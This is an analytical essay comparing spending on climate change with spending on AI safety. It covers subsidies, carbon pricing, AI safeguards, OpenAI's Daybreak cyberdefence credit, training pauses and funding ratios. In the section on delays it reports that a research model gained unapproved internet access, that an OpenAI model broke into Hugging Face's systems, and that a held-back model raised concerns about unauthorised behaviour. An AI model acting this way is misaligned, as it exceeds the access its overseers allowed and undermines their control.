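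The subsidy figure may soon fall sharply. In July 2025 the United States repealed or limited most of its recent clean energy tax credits, which cut its projected energy spending through 2030 from $165 billion a year to $50 billion. China has replaced feed-in tariffs for new solar and wind farms with auctions. Auctions and other market-based schemes should account for almost 60% of new large renewable projects between 2025 and 2030. Falling subsidies can be a sign of success, since cheap technologies need less support. But the American cuts were a political decision to do less, and a spending total doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

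Governments also subsidize fossil fuels. In 2024 they kept these fuels cheap for consumers at a cost of about $600 billion, often by holding prices below world levels, and gave oil and gas producers another $27 billion. Subtracting these sums from clean subsidies, which would give a negative number, would be a mistake in a measure of neglectedness, because money that makes climate change worse doesn't undo the learning that clean subsidies paid for. Fossil fuel subsidies do make the problem larger and harder to solve, so they belong in an assessment of scale and tractability.

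### Carbon prices and regulation

Some climate policies impose costs without any government spending. A carbon price charges companies for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, through a tax or permits they must buy. Carbon prices now cover 59% of the world's emissions from power generation.

Suppose a power company emits a million tonnes a year and faces a carbon price of $50 a tonne. It cuts 200,000 tonnes by running its gas plants more and its coal plants less, which adds $6 million to its fuel bill. It then pays $40 million for the 800,000 tonnes it still emits.

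Neither payment appears in a research budget, or in CPI's or the IEA's investment total, because the company built nothing new. Only the $6 million is a cost of cutting emissions. The $40 million moves from the company to the government, which can use it for schools or tax cuts. Adding up carbon-price revenue would therefore overstate the cost of cutting emissions, but ignoring carbon prices would leave that cost out. If the company had built a solar farm instead, CPI would have counted the farm but not the carbon price that made it worth building.

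Regulation also creates costs that a research-only comparison omits. Since January 2025, European Union rules have required oil and gas companies to find and repair methane leaks. The inspectors' wages aren't research spending, and finance totals exclude them too because they are a running cost. Other rules do affect investment figures. When a government requires new cars to use less fuel, the IEA can count the extra cost of a more efficient model, though drivers may recover that money through lower fuel bills, leaving no lasting cost.

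Effort of this kind can also shrink without any budget changing. In 2025 governments withdrew, relaxed or delayed efficiency rules covering 30% of regulated energy use, and introduced stricter ones for 17%. The largest change was to US fuel economy standards for cars.

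## AI safety effort outside research budgets

Comparing only research budgets also leaves out some AI safety work. AI companies pay to run safeguards on their products, OpenAI has promised $1 billion of help for organisations that defend essential services, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed new models. Together, these efforts could cost more than all AI safety research, though companies publish too few figures to be sure. They still cost far less than climate deployment.

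### Safeguards on products in use

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists common ways to limit what a model can do or what people can do with it. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, run classifiers (programs that check requests and answers for signs of misuse), and monitor users' behaviour over time.

OpenAI trains its models to behave as intended, restricts which files and networks they can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors for anything that gets through, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report by 日本時事新聞 on the company's document *Managing frontier AI risk*. Outside testers examine the most capable models before release. After release, staff and AI agents look for accounts that are misusing them.

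Working out how to train a model to behave well is mostly research. The other safety measures are closer to deployment, because the company pays for them again with each new model or each day of use.

Among safety measures, classifiers have the clearest published figures for overhead. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that a classifier system designed to block misuse for weapons, such as biological weapons, added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. A version from early 2026 added about 1% to computing and refused about 0.05% of requests.

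Suppose a company spends $20 billion a year (an invented figure) on computing to answer customers' requests. The early system would cost it $4.8 billion a year and the later one $200 million. Either cost would be lower if the company used the classifiers only on its most capable models. As with solar panels, falling costs make spending a poor measure of progress, because a company can spend far less on a filter without weakening its protection.

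Wrongly refused requests cost the company little directly, but they take up users' time, which no safety budget includes. If users make 100 million ordinary requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.38% means 380,000 refusals a day, and a rate of 0.05% means 50,000. Most people can rephrase the question or use another product, but a biologist may lose much more time if the filter keeps blocking legitimate work.

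No leading AI company seems to publish the total cost of its safeguards or the number of people who work on them. Security costs are especially hard to divide between safety and commercial purposes, because the same guards, passwords and network controls protect a model from foreign governments that could use it to do harm and from competitors that could profit from it.

### OpenAI's $1 billion for cyberdefence

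Daybreak is OpenAI's set of AI tools for finding and fixing security flaws. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI commits $1 billion to helping organisations that can't afford much security, including water utilities, electric grid operators, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and the volunteers who maintain free software. OpenAI wants them to use all of this help within about six months.

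The sum is almost twice what eleven AI safety funders gave in 2025. It is the closest thing in AI safety to a clean-energy subsidy, because it makes an existing protective product cheaper to use. The table compares it with the US tax credit for solar power.

| | Solar tax credit | Daybreak commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers | OpenAI, which also sells the product |
| What the recipient gets | $6,000 off tax on a $20,000 system | Credit for OpenAI's tools, training and support |
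| Choice of supplier | Any | OpenAI and its partners |
| How to value it | Cash | Probably list price |
| Effect on later prices | Large while the technology was young | Probably small |

OpenAI says in one passage that the $1 billion covers access, training, technical support and partnerships, and in another that it is all subsidised access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* calls it credit against OpenAI's own products, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* also points out that it isn't cash.

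A dollar of credit may cost OpenAI much less than a dollar. Suppose a water utility gets free use of tools with a list price of $100,000, and the computing and support cost OpenAI $40,000. If the utility would never have bought the tools, the credit costs OpenAI $40,000. If the utility would have paid full price, OpenAI gives up $100,000 of revenue. On these invented figures, the whole commitment would cost between $400 million and $1 billion, or less if organisations don't use all the credit.

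A discount can even be profitable. A week after announcing the $1 billion, OpenAI offered government security teams half-price access to Daybreak Blue, the version for common defensive work (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). Daybreak Red, for more sensitive work, stayed at full price. If a government team used $100,000 of Daybreak Blue at the same invented cost, it would pay $50,000 and OpenAI would make $10,000, but OpenAI could still describe the deal as a $50,000 subsidy. OpenAI's announcements don't make clear whether such discounts count towards the $1 billion.

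The programme could also win customers for OpenAI. The government offer is part of a 27-month agreement that waives a $15 monthly fee per user, and about 23 million public employees are eligible. An agency that builds its routines around OpenAI's tools may keep paying for them after the discounts end. Solar manufacturers also gain customers from tax credits, but households can claim the credit for any brand.

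Solar subsidies also made panels cheaper for people who never received a subsidy. Daybreak is unlikely to do the same for AI, because $1 billion is small in an industry where Anthropic alone takes in $16.8 billion a quarter. It could still help people outside the programme, because when a volunteer fixes a flaw in widely used free software, everyone who installs the update is safer.

In climate terms, much of this is adaptation. A utility that repairs its software, like a town that builds a flood wall, limits the damage without removing the danger. CPI counts flood defences in its $2 trillion, which is a good reason to count Daybreak as AI safety spending, at least where it protects against severe attacks.

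OpenAI is also adding to the danger. It launched GPT-6 Astra, which it rates "Critical" for cyber capability, on the same day as the $1 billion commitment. Like fossil fuel subsidies, the launch makes the problem larger, but it doesn't cancel the help that the utilities receive.

### Training delays and held-back models

Companies can also reduce risk by delaying development. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft, and that no incident prompted the decision.

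OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI used the time to investigate and to add two independent barriers. Earlier that summer, the company had stopped some training for two weeks, which Fortune described as its first pause for safety reasons.

OpenAI has also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but the company was worried about unauthorised behaviour.

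These delays cost money because a company earns nothing from a model it hasn't released. The loss doesn't appear in any safety budget, because accounts record what a company spends, not what it could have earned. Researchers' salaries and computing bills continue during a pause, and the company records them under the same headings as before.

How much a delay costs depends mainly on competitors. Suppose a new model would bring in $2 billion of profit a quarter for a year before something better replaced it:

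- If everything simply happens six weeks later, the company still earns the full $8 billion. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the wait costs it about $92 million.
- If a competitor's better model arrives on the original date anyway, the company loses six weeks of profit, or about $923 million.

Both companies suggest their position is closer to the second case. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Neither company has quantified its loss, and both have an interest in making it sound large.

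The loss may be small if the company uses its computers for other work. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of their training, as it might have done anyway. Outsiders can't easily check this, but another reader replied that faking a pause would be a serious risk for the company because an employee would probably expose it.

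A costly delay doesn't necessarily improve safety much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, models the six-week delay for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low.

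Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland expects the wait to achieve more if the company keeps it up while AI increasingly speeds up AI development. It would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

The benefit also depends on how companies use the time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in September that companies needed to use it to put serious preventive controls in place, and that these still seemed to be missing.

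Anyone who counts lost AI profits should also count the equivalent losses for climate change. When a government closes a coal plant ten years early, the owner loses ten years of income from it, and CPI's total doesn't include this lost income either.

### The cost of complying with the law

Nobody seems to have made a sound estimate of what the EU AI Act costs developers of the most capable models. The European Commission's cost study dates from 2021, before lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models. It mainly covers specific high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, so multiplying its figures by the number of AI companies would give a meaningless total.

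Much of the compliance cost would also overlap with spending on the safeguards above. OpenAI has published a governance framework explaining how its existing safety practices fit the Act's code of practice and a Californian law. If a company was already testing its models for dangerous capabilities, complying adds only the cost of extra tests, paperwork and lawyers. Counting its whole testing budget as a compliance cost would count the same money twice.

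### Would companies do this anyway?

Someone could object that none of this belongs in AI safety spending because companies would do most of it for commercial reasons. Businesses don't want to buy an AI agent that breaks into other people's systems, and a company that lets criminals misuse its model risks lawsuits and bad publicity. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list their shares when OpenAI made its $1 billion commitment, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026).

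The objection is strong for ordinary security and for GPT-6.1 Astra. A carmaker that delays a new model because its brakes are unreliable protects its drivers but also avoids a recall. The objection is also fairly strong for Daybreak, since the programme introduces OpenAI's tools to thousands of potential customers.

It is weaker for long training delays, which commercial pressure mostly discourages. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might prefer that everyone slowed down, but each gains by continuing, whatever the others do. Amodei's earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) also warns that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom.

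Amodei's later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), however, describes how safety practices can benefit a company. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then usually become more interested in the practice, he says. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) gives a more mixed account in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He writes that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

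The motive behind OpenAI's pauses is particularly hard to judge. After one of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company had to investigate regardless of whether it cared more about severe risks or its reputation. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of a willingness to make sacrifices for safety, since no incident forced it.

Whatever the answer, the same test has to apply to climate finance. A developer who builds a solar farm because it is the cheapest source of electricity has a commercial motive, and CPI still counts its whole cost. Suppose the farm costs $100 million and the developer would have built it even if nobody cared about the climate. Suppose an AI company also spends $100 million on safeguards, of which it would have spent $70 million anyway to please customers and avoid lawsuits.

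| Rule | Solar farm | AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Count all the money | $100 million | $100 million |
| Count only what concern about the problem added | $0 | $30 million |

As with research done for other reasons, either rule is defensible if it applies to both climate and AI spending. The strict rule would remove far more money from the climate total than from the AI total.

The strict rule is also hard to apply because public policy creates some commercial motives. Solar farms are profitable today partly because earlier subsidies made panels cheap. Misuse filters may make commercial sense partly because regulators and courts can punish companies that lack them. Classifying either by this year's decision alone would make it look purely commercial and miss the public effort behind it.

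### How much of AI safety is still research

The critics' second premise, that AI safety spending is almost entirely research, looks weaker once these costs are included. A rough calculation for 2026 starts with the roughly $1.8 billion that donors expect to give, of which perhaps $1.5 billion pays for research. It assumes that AI companies spend another $1 billion on safety research and between $0.5 billion and $3 billion on safeguards, though both company figures are invented. It values Daybreak at $0.4 billion to $1 billion, as in the example above.

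| $ billion | Without safeguards or Daybreak | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research by donors and companies | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Donors' other spending | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Daybreak | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Safeguards | 0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| **Total** | **2.8** | **3.7** | **6.8** |
| **Research share** | **89%** | **68%** | **37%** |

The result depends mostly on the cost of safeguards, which is the least certain number. The table leaves out training delays because forgone profit isn't spending. Daybreak is a single commitment, so the research share could rise again in 2027 if OpenAI doesn't renew it.

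The description "almost entirely research" may therefore be wrong for the field as a whole, though it roughly fits what donors fund. The weaker claim that AI safety has no deployment spending on the scale of climate change still holds. Even in the high estimate, AI safety's other spending is only 1.7 times its research spending, whereas climate finance is about nine times even the broadest estimate of energy research spending.

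## How the ratio changes with the basis chosen

In 2025 the world committed about $3,700 to climate projects for every dollar that eleven funders gave to AI safety. Counting only public energy research on the climate side lowers the ratio to about 100 to 1, and using the $1.8 billion forecast for AI safety in 2026 would lower it further, to about 30 to 1. The ratio is between 7 and 33 to 1 for donors alone and several hundred to 1 for governments alone. Climate change receives more money on every basis with reasonably complete data.

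### The factor of 37

Each ratio is climate spending divided by AI safety spending. Switching from total finance to public energy research changes only the climate figure, from $2,060 billion to $55 billion. This divides the ratio by about 37 whatever the estimate of AI safety spending, whether $0.3 billion or $3 billion.

The factor depends heavily on which research is counted. Adding the $160 billion that companies spend on energy research cuts it to about 10. Counting only the $43 billion of public spending on low-emissions energy research raises it to about 48.

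A strict comparison of research with research must also exclude AI grants that pay for other things. If 70% to 88% of grant money pays for research, as in the sample of large grants, switching from total finance to research budgets divides the ratio by only 26 to 33. For low-emissions research in 2025, the strict ratio is about 90 to 110 to 1. This is close to the cruder 100 to 1 because removing fossil-fuel research lowers the ratio about as much as removing non-research grants raises it.

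The R&D budgets of single companies show the size of the gap without a global estimate. The solar manufacturer Jinko Solar spent an average of $780 million a year on R&D between 2022 and 2024, according to the IEA. That is more than all eleven AI safety funders combined gave in 2025. Volkswagen averaged $23 billion, and if two-fifths of that went to energy, the share the IEA assumes for carmakers in general, it spent about $9 billion a year on energy research. Most of this money goes to improving existing products, so it isn't closely comparable to research on an unsolved safety problem.

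### Governments against governments

The ratio of 100 to 1 compares public spending on climate change with private donations for AI safety. Governments spend much less on AI safety than private donors do, so the gap is wider when only government spending is counted for both.

Britain has the largest programme. Its science ministry, DSIT (2025), budgeted £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. The £66 million is about $89 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts £120 million to $161 million. DSIT lists the whole sum as R&D, although much of the institute's work is testing.

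The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has $11 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). Some of that pays for promoting American AI abroad, so counting all of it as safety spending overstates the amount.

Britain and the United States together therefore spend about $100 million a year. Figures for other countries are poor. The website veda.ng repeats a 2024 estimate by the think tank CSIS that most national institutes had budgets of around $10 million a year. If each of the eight other members of the institutes' international network spends that much, they add $80 million. British and American research programmes outside the institutes add about $26 million a year if their announced totals cover four years, a period assumed here without a source. The total is between $100 million a year, counting only the British and American sum above, and $210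 million, counting everything. Both figures are higher than the earlier estimate of $85 million a year, which spread announced totals over four years.

Set against $55 billion of public energy research, this gives a ratio of about 270 to 550 to 1.

The gap may narrow soon. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces another £120 million for the British institute but doesn't say over how many years, and the US government has asked Congress to raise the US centre's budget to $28 million. If Britain spread the new money over three years and Congress agreed to the request, governments' total spending on AI risk could reach about $270 million a year, which would make the ratio about 200 to 1.

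A broader definition of AI safety would change the government figure far more. The British budget also includes £40 million for a unit that will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026), which clearly fits the definition used here. Another £165 million for biosecurity and £154 million for cyber defence are harder to classify, since a laboratory that detects dangerous pathogens is useful whether or not anyone used AI to make them. With the institute's £120 million, the package comes to £479 million, or about $640 million. That is more than the eleven funders gave in 2025, though the government may spend it over several years.

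### Donors against donors

ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion to climate mitigation (cutting emissions) in 2024, or about 2.1% of all philanthropic giving worldwide. By the same measure, the $0.55 billion for AI safety in 2025 would be less than 0.1%.

Spending on climate change is 21 to 33 times spending on AI risk. Including adaptation raises the ratio only slightly, to between 23 and 35 to 1. The adaptation figure is the $870m in philanthropic funding that Holder reports for a single recent year in *Global philanthropic funding for climate adaptation more than doubles to $870m*.

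Leaving out individual donors makes a bigger difference. *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026) puts 2024 funding for mitigation at $6 billion, which is 11 times the AI total for 2025 but only about 3 times the total forecast for 2026. The $6 billion appears to cover only foundations, while the AI total includes money from wealthy individuals, so the comparison probably understates climate funding relative to AI funding.

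Clean electricity, the best-funded area of climate giving, received $840 million in 2024. Donors to AI safety gave less than that in 2025 and are forecast to give about twice as much in 2026.

Comparing what donors give to each cause doesn't satisfy the critics, because it doesn't account for what the money pays for. It is still useful to a foundation that wants to know what its peers are doing.

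### Companies and subsidies on both sides

Companies do a lot of research on both problems, and including them on only one side distorts the result. Using 2026 AI funding, and the invented $1 billion a year for safety research inside AI companies:

- with no companies on either side, the ratio is 31 to 1
- with companies only on the AI side, it is 20 to 1
- with companies only on the climate side, it is 120 to 1
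- with companies on both sides, it is 77 to 1

The $1 billion estimate could easily be wrong. At $0.2 billion the last ratio would be about 108, and at $5 billion it would be about 32. It would fall to 10 only if AI companies spent about $20 billion a year on safety research, which is about 30% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. That amount seems far too high for research aimed at severe risks, but perhaps not for everything the whole industry does to make models follow instructions.

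Deployment subsidies for clean technology add $180 billion to $260 billion to the $43 billion of public low-emissions research. The nearest AI equivalent is OpenAI's Daybreak commitment, which adds perhaps $0.4 billion to $1 billion to the $1.8 billion from donors. With research and subsidies combined, climate spending is 80 to 140 times AI risk spending. Leaving out Daybreak, a single company's programme, would raise this to 120 to 170 times.

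The broadest basis counts everything. Total climate finance plus low-emissions public research comes to about $2,100 billion. Most public research is missing from the finance total, so adding the two counts little money twice. The AI side, including donors' grants, company research, safeguards and Daybreak, comes to $3.7 billion to $6.8 billion. On this basis, climate spending is about 310 to 570 times AI risk spending.

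That is only about 4 to 7 times the ratio of 77 for research spending that includes companies. Much of the factor of 37 therefore comes from changing the basis for climate spending but not for AI spending, though the size of the reduction depends on invented figures for companies.

### The ratios in one table

Where a row has two AI figures, the first is the eleven funders' grants in 2025 and the second is the amount forecast for 2026. The ratios are in the same order.

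| Basis | Climate, $ billion | AI, $ billion | Ratio to 1 | Source, apart from AI funders | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total climate finance | 2,060 (2025) | 0.55; 1.8 | 3,700; 1,100 | Abraham and colleagues | Loans and purchases against grants |
| Climate grants | 134 (2024) | 0.55; 1.8 | 240; 74 | Abraham and colleagues | Some climate grants buy hardware |
| Public and company energy research | 215 (2024–25) | 0.55; 1.8 | 390; 120 | IEA | Companies on the climate side only |
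| Public energy research | 55 (2025) | 0.55; 1.8 | 100; 31 | IEA | Public against private money; includes fossil fuels |
| Public low-emissions research | 43 (2024–25) | 0.55; 1.8 | 78; 24 | IEA | Public against private money; any motive counts for climate |
| Research grants that mention climate terms | 1.5 (average, 1990–2018) | 0.55; 1.8 | 3; 0.8 | Overland and Sovacool | Old and very incomplete climate data |
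| Government research | 55 (2025) | 0.10–0.21 (2024–26) | 270–550 | IEA; DSIT; Gates and Szakal; veda.ng | Energy research against institutes that mostly test models |
| Philanthropy | 11.7–18.4 (2024) | 0.55; 1.8 | 21–33; 7–10 | ClimateWorks | Different years; leaves out adaptation |
| Research including companies | 215 (2024–25) | 2.8 (2026) | 77 | IEA | Invented figure for AI companies |
| Public or donor funding plus subsidies | 223–303 (2024–25) | 2.2–2.8 (2026) | 80–140 | IEA; Daunit and colleagues | Subsidies from ten countries only; Daybreak is credit, not cash |
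| Everything | 2,100 (2025) | 3.7–6.8 (2026) | 310–570 | Abraham and colleagues; IEA | Invented figures for AI companies |

### One year of growth in AI funding

Using 2026 instead of 2025 figures for AI risk spending divides every ratio based on the eleven funders by 3.3. The climate figures change far less in a year. Climate finance grew by about 2.5% in 2025, public energy research fell by 2%, and company energy research grew by 1% in 2024, the latest year with data.

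Based on Coefficient Giving's figures, public spending on energy research was about 330 times its AI safety grants in 2024 and about 160 times in 2025. If the organisation gives $1 billion in 2026, the ratio will fall to about 55, and the 2024 ratio would be about six times too high.

The 2026 total is a forecast, and the $600 million it includes from Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation is partly guesswork. If each gave half as much as expected, the total would be $1.5 billion and the ratio for public energy research would be 37 to 1 instead of 31 to 1.

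Multi-year grants affect the ratio more. If recipients spent half of each grant in the year they received it and half in the next, they would spend about $1.2 billion in 2026, and the ratio would be about 47 to 1. The same assumption lowers total climate finance for 2025 by only about 1%, because that total has hardly grown.

### Mismatches that favour each side

Several mismatches in the research rows make AI safety look more neglected than it is, which helps people who want more spending on it. For example, the AI figure counts donors' grants but leaves out government spending. Adding the $0.10 billion to $0.21 billion that governments spend lowers the 2025 ratio for public energy research from 100 to between 73 and 85.

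The difference in definitions probably matters more, because the climate figure includes energy research whatever its motive, while the AI figure includes only research intended to improve safety. Removing fossil fuel research lowers the 2025 ratio to 78, and also removing nuclear power and demonstration projects lowers it to about 47. No published figure allows a matching correction to the AI total.

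Other mismatches help the critics. Energy statistics leave out most research on farming and adaptation and nearly all climate science, and including these would raise the climate figure. The 2026 AI total includes grants that recipients will spend later. The philanthropic ratio of 7 to 10 compares climate giving in 2024 with AI giving in 2026. If climate giving grew by 20% a year over those two years (an invented rate), the ratio would be 9 to 15.

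The ratio of 3,700 also compares mostly loans and investments for climate with grants for AI risk. Counting only climate grants removes this difference and lowers the ratio to 240, which is higher than the ratio for public energy research.

### Conclusions that survive a change of basis

Climate change receives more money than AI safety in every row except one. The exception is the search for research grants that mention climate terms, which found $1.5 billion a year, slightly less than the AI total forecast for 2026. The $1.5 billion is a minimum, so it can't show that AI safety receives more than climate research.

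Governments also neglect AI safety more than donors do. For 2025, the ratio of climate spending to AI safety spending is at least eight times as high for governments as for philanthropy, and no plausible correction to the smaller institutes' budgets would eliminate that difference.

Climate change gets thousands of times as much money as AI risk only when total climate finance is compared with donors' grants for AI risk. Every other basis gives a ratio in the hundreds or lower, including the one that counts all funding on both sides. Critics are right to object to the largest ratio, but on the default figures, the research budget for climate change is still at least about 20 times that for AI risk.

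Whether the gap is large enough to affect a ranking depends on the basis and the year. On the 80,000 Hours scale, where a factor of ten is worth two points, AI safety leads by about seven points on neglectedness when the basis is total finance in 2025. The lead is four points for public energy research in 2025 and three in 2026, and about two for philanthropy in 2026. If the two problems score equally on scale and tractability, a year's growth in AI funding reduces a clear lead of four points to a narrow one of three on the public energy research basis.

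## Which spending figure shows where extra money does most

The critics' third premise is that a fair comparison counts the same kind of activity for both problems. Such a comparison shows a donor how much the next dollar would achieve only if deployment doesn't affect the value of research. If deployment can do the same job as research, leaving deployment out can make a dollar of research look ten times as useful as it is. If deployment makes research more useful, a large deployment budget is a reason to fund more research, which is the opposite of the conclusion usually drawn from total climate finance.

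### Why the next dollar does less in a larger field

A standard assumption is that each doubling of spending solves about the same further share of a problem. As a formula:

benefit = k ln(R)

Suppose the total good done by spending R is k ln R, where ln is the natural logarithm and k reflects how much the problem matters and how well it responds to money. The marginal return, meaning the good done by the next dollar, is then k/R. If k is the same for two fields, the next dollar does 100 times as much good in a field that spends $0.55 billion as in one that spends $55 billion. The comparison therefore depends on which spending R includes.

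In a post for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt argued that returns should often follow this curve when nobody knows how hard a problem is. Suppose a solution is equally likely to cost up to $10 million, $10 million to $100 million, or $100 million to $1 billion. The first $10 million then gives a one-in-three chance of success, and the next $90 million adds another one-in-three chance. Cotton-Barratt also applied the curve to whole fields, such as an area of research or lobbying for a range of related policies, as long as their problems are one-off and not too similar.

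Solar farms don't meet that condition. The thousandth displaces about as much coal as the first, until the grid has more midday power than it can use. Spending on such purchases can therefore double without halving the value of the next one. That makes the $2 trillion a poor number to use in this formula, which is a better reason than fairness for the critics to leave it out.

The formula can also fail for research. *Against neglectedness* points out that it doesn't suit causes where work achieves little until someone combines all the parts. If a safety system needs ten parts that cost $10 million each and is useless without all ten, the last $10 million produces the whole benefit, although under the formula it is the least valuable.

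Even where the formula fits, R could mean this year's spending or all spending to date. *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (Lizka, 2025), a guide to mistakes in rough estimates of importance, tractability and neglectedness, uses all spending to date because earlier work has already taken the easiest opportunities. Counting past spending makes a young field look more neglected. By the end of 2026, AI safety will have received roughly $3 billion in grants. If public energy research had averaged $20 billion a year for 40 years (a hypothetical figure), it would have received $800 billion, and the ratio would be about 270 to 1, compared with 31 to 1 for 2026 alone.

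### What happens to research when deployment doubles

Suppose a field spends 10 on research (R) and 90 on deployment (D). The table shows how the value of the next research dollar changes if deployment doubles to 180. The last column shows the change if research doubles instead, with *a* set to 0.5 in the bottom row.

| How the two combine | Benefit | If deployment doubles | If research doubles |
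|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable | k ln(R + D) | −47% | −9% |
| Separate | k ln(R) + m ln(D) | No change | −50% |
| Complements | A × R^a × D^0.5 | +41% | −29% |

If research and deployment are interchangeable, total spending is the right basis for comparison. The next research dollar is then worth k/100 at first and k/190 afterwards, which is 47% less. Counting only the research budget would give k/10, ten times the correct initial value. Solar panels are a partial example of this interchangeability, because manufacturers learn from production some of what would otherwise require laboratory research.

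Research on methane from cattle is closer to the separate case, because installing solar panels does not advance it. The next research dollar is worth k/10 however much the world spends on panels, so the critics' basis is correct. If AI safety research is also separate, the 3.3-fold growth in grants that donors expect between 2025 and 2026 would cut the value of the next dollar by about 70%.

If research and deployment are complements, each makes the other more useful, and the next research dollar is worth *a* × benefit / R. The research budget, R, is still the right number to divide by, but more deployment, D, increases the benefit. Doubling D multiplies the benefit by the square root of 2, or about 1.41. An invention that made solar power 1% cheaper would have saved about $5.7 billion on the $567 billion that people spent on it in 2024, and more in a larger market. Comparing total finance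 wrongly counts that market as a sign that research is crowded, while comparing research budgets misses the value that the market adds to research.

Real climate research mixes all three cases. *Guide to the changing landscape of climate philanthropy* (Ackva, Sandkühler and Buxton-Walsh, 2021), written for Founders Pledge, which runs a climate fund for donors, recommends backing technologies that would matter most if the mainstream ones fail. It cites a set of models whose median estimate of climate damage rises about fivefold between 1.5 and 3 degrees of warming, and about eightfold again between 3 and 6 degrees. A backup technology is worth most in the hottest scenarios. Successful deployment of solar power and electric cars makes those scenarios less likely, so it partly replaces research on backup technologies, even though the technologies have nothing in common.

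### A safety method that works but is expensive to install

Suppose researchers spend $50 million and discover a reliable way to keep advanced AI under human control, but using it costs AI companies $20 billion a year. Total AI safety spending would rise from perhaps $2.8 billion to almost $23 billion. The field's neglectedness score on the 80,000 Hours scale would fall by nearly two points just as the problem came close to being solved.

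The total would be a poor guide to where an extra dollar would do the most good. Finding a second method would be less urgent once the first existed. Making the first method 1% cheaper would save $200 million a year, four times what it cost to discover. Paying for the method at a company that couldn't afford it might do more good than either, until every company had it.

The $2 trillion spent on climate change is large partly because solar panels and electric cars work and people want to buy them. Spending on AI risk may be small because people have ignored the problem, or because there is not yet much worth funding. A donor's money would probably do more in the first case.

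Low spending can also mislead. If the new method cost only $1 million a year to run, AI safety would look just as neglected after the problem had been solved.

### Neglected solutions to well-funded problems

In *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, Linsefors and Dawn (2023) argue for measuring spending on each solution instead of each problem. For instance, preventing nuclear war and nuclear winter receives hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but only a small fraction pays for research on producing food without sunlight afterwards.

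Their climate example shows how easily this method goes wrong. They thought few organisations worked on protecting rainforests, but a reader replied that natural solutions are among the best-funded parts of climate philanthropy. Another reader, who works in biotechnology, described a company that builds sensors using an unusual kind of molecule. It has almost no competitors among companies that use the same molecule, but a great many if one counts everyone who sells tests. That reader also warned that a solution may be neglected for a good reason.

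Founders Pledge has looked for neglected solutions more systematically. Ackva and colleagues found that donors favoured renewable electricity and forests over heavy industry, heavy-duty transport, advanced nuclear power and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. About 45% of climate philanthropy went to the United States and Europe, which will produce at most 15% of future emissions. But those regions also have much of the world's capacity to innovate, and the indirect effects of their climate policies can easily be ten times the domestic ones, so Ackva and colleagues didn't conclude that this was a mistake.

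The size of climate finance can make a small grant more valuable. In Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025* (2025), fund manager Johannes Ackva puts philanthropy at about 1/200th of all climate spending and advises donors to support groups that influence how the rest is spent. (ClimateWorks' figures for 2024 imply a larger share, between 1/170th and 1/110th.) In 2025 the fund gave $1 million to coordinate eight conservative groups defending a US government office that lends to new energy projects. Congress kept the office and created a programme with $1 billion in funding authority.

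Founders Pledge credits the campaign, though Congress might have done the same without it. If the $1 million grant raised the chance of that outcome by one percentage point (an invented figure), it secured an expected $10 million of funding authority. This is the complements case, in which advocacy is worth more because there is more public money to influence.

Such funding gaps can close quickly. In late 2024, all the right-of-centre American groups working on climate and clean energy together received only about $30 million a year. In 2025, Founders Pledge committed $22.8 million to building up that field, though the work will take several years.

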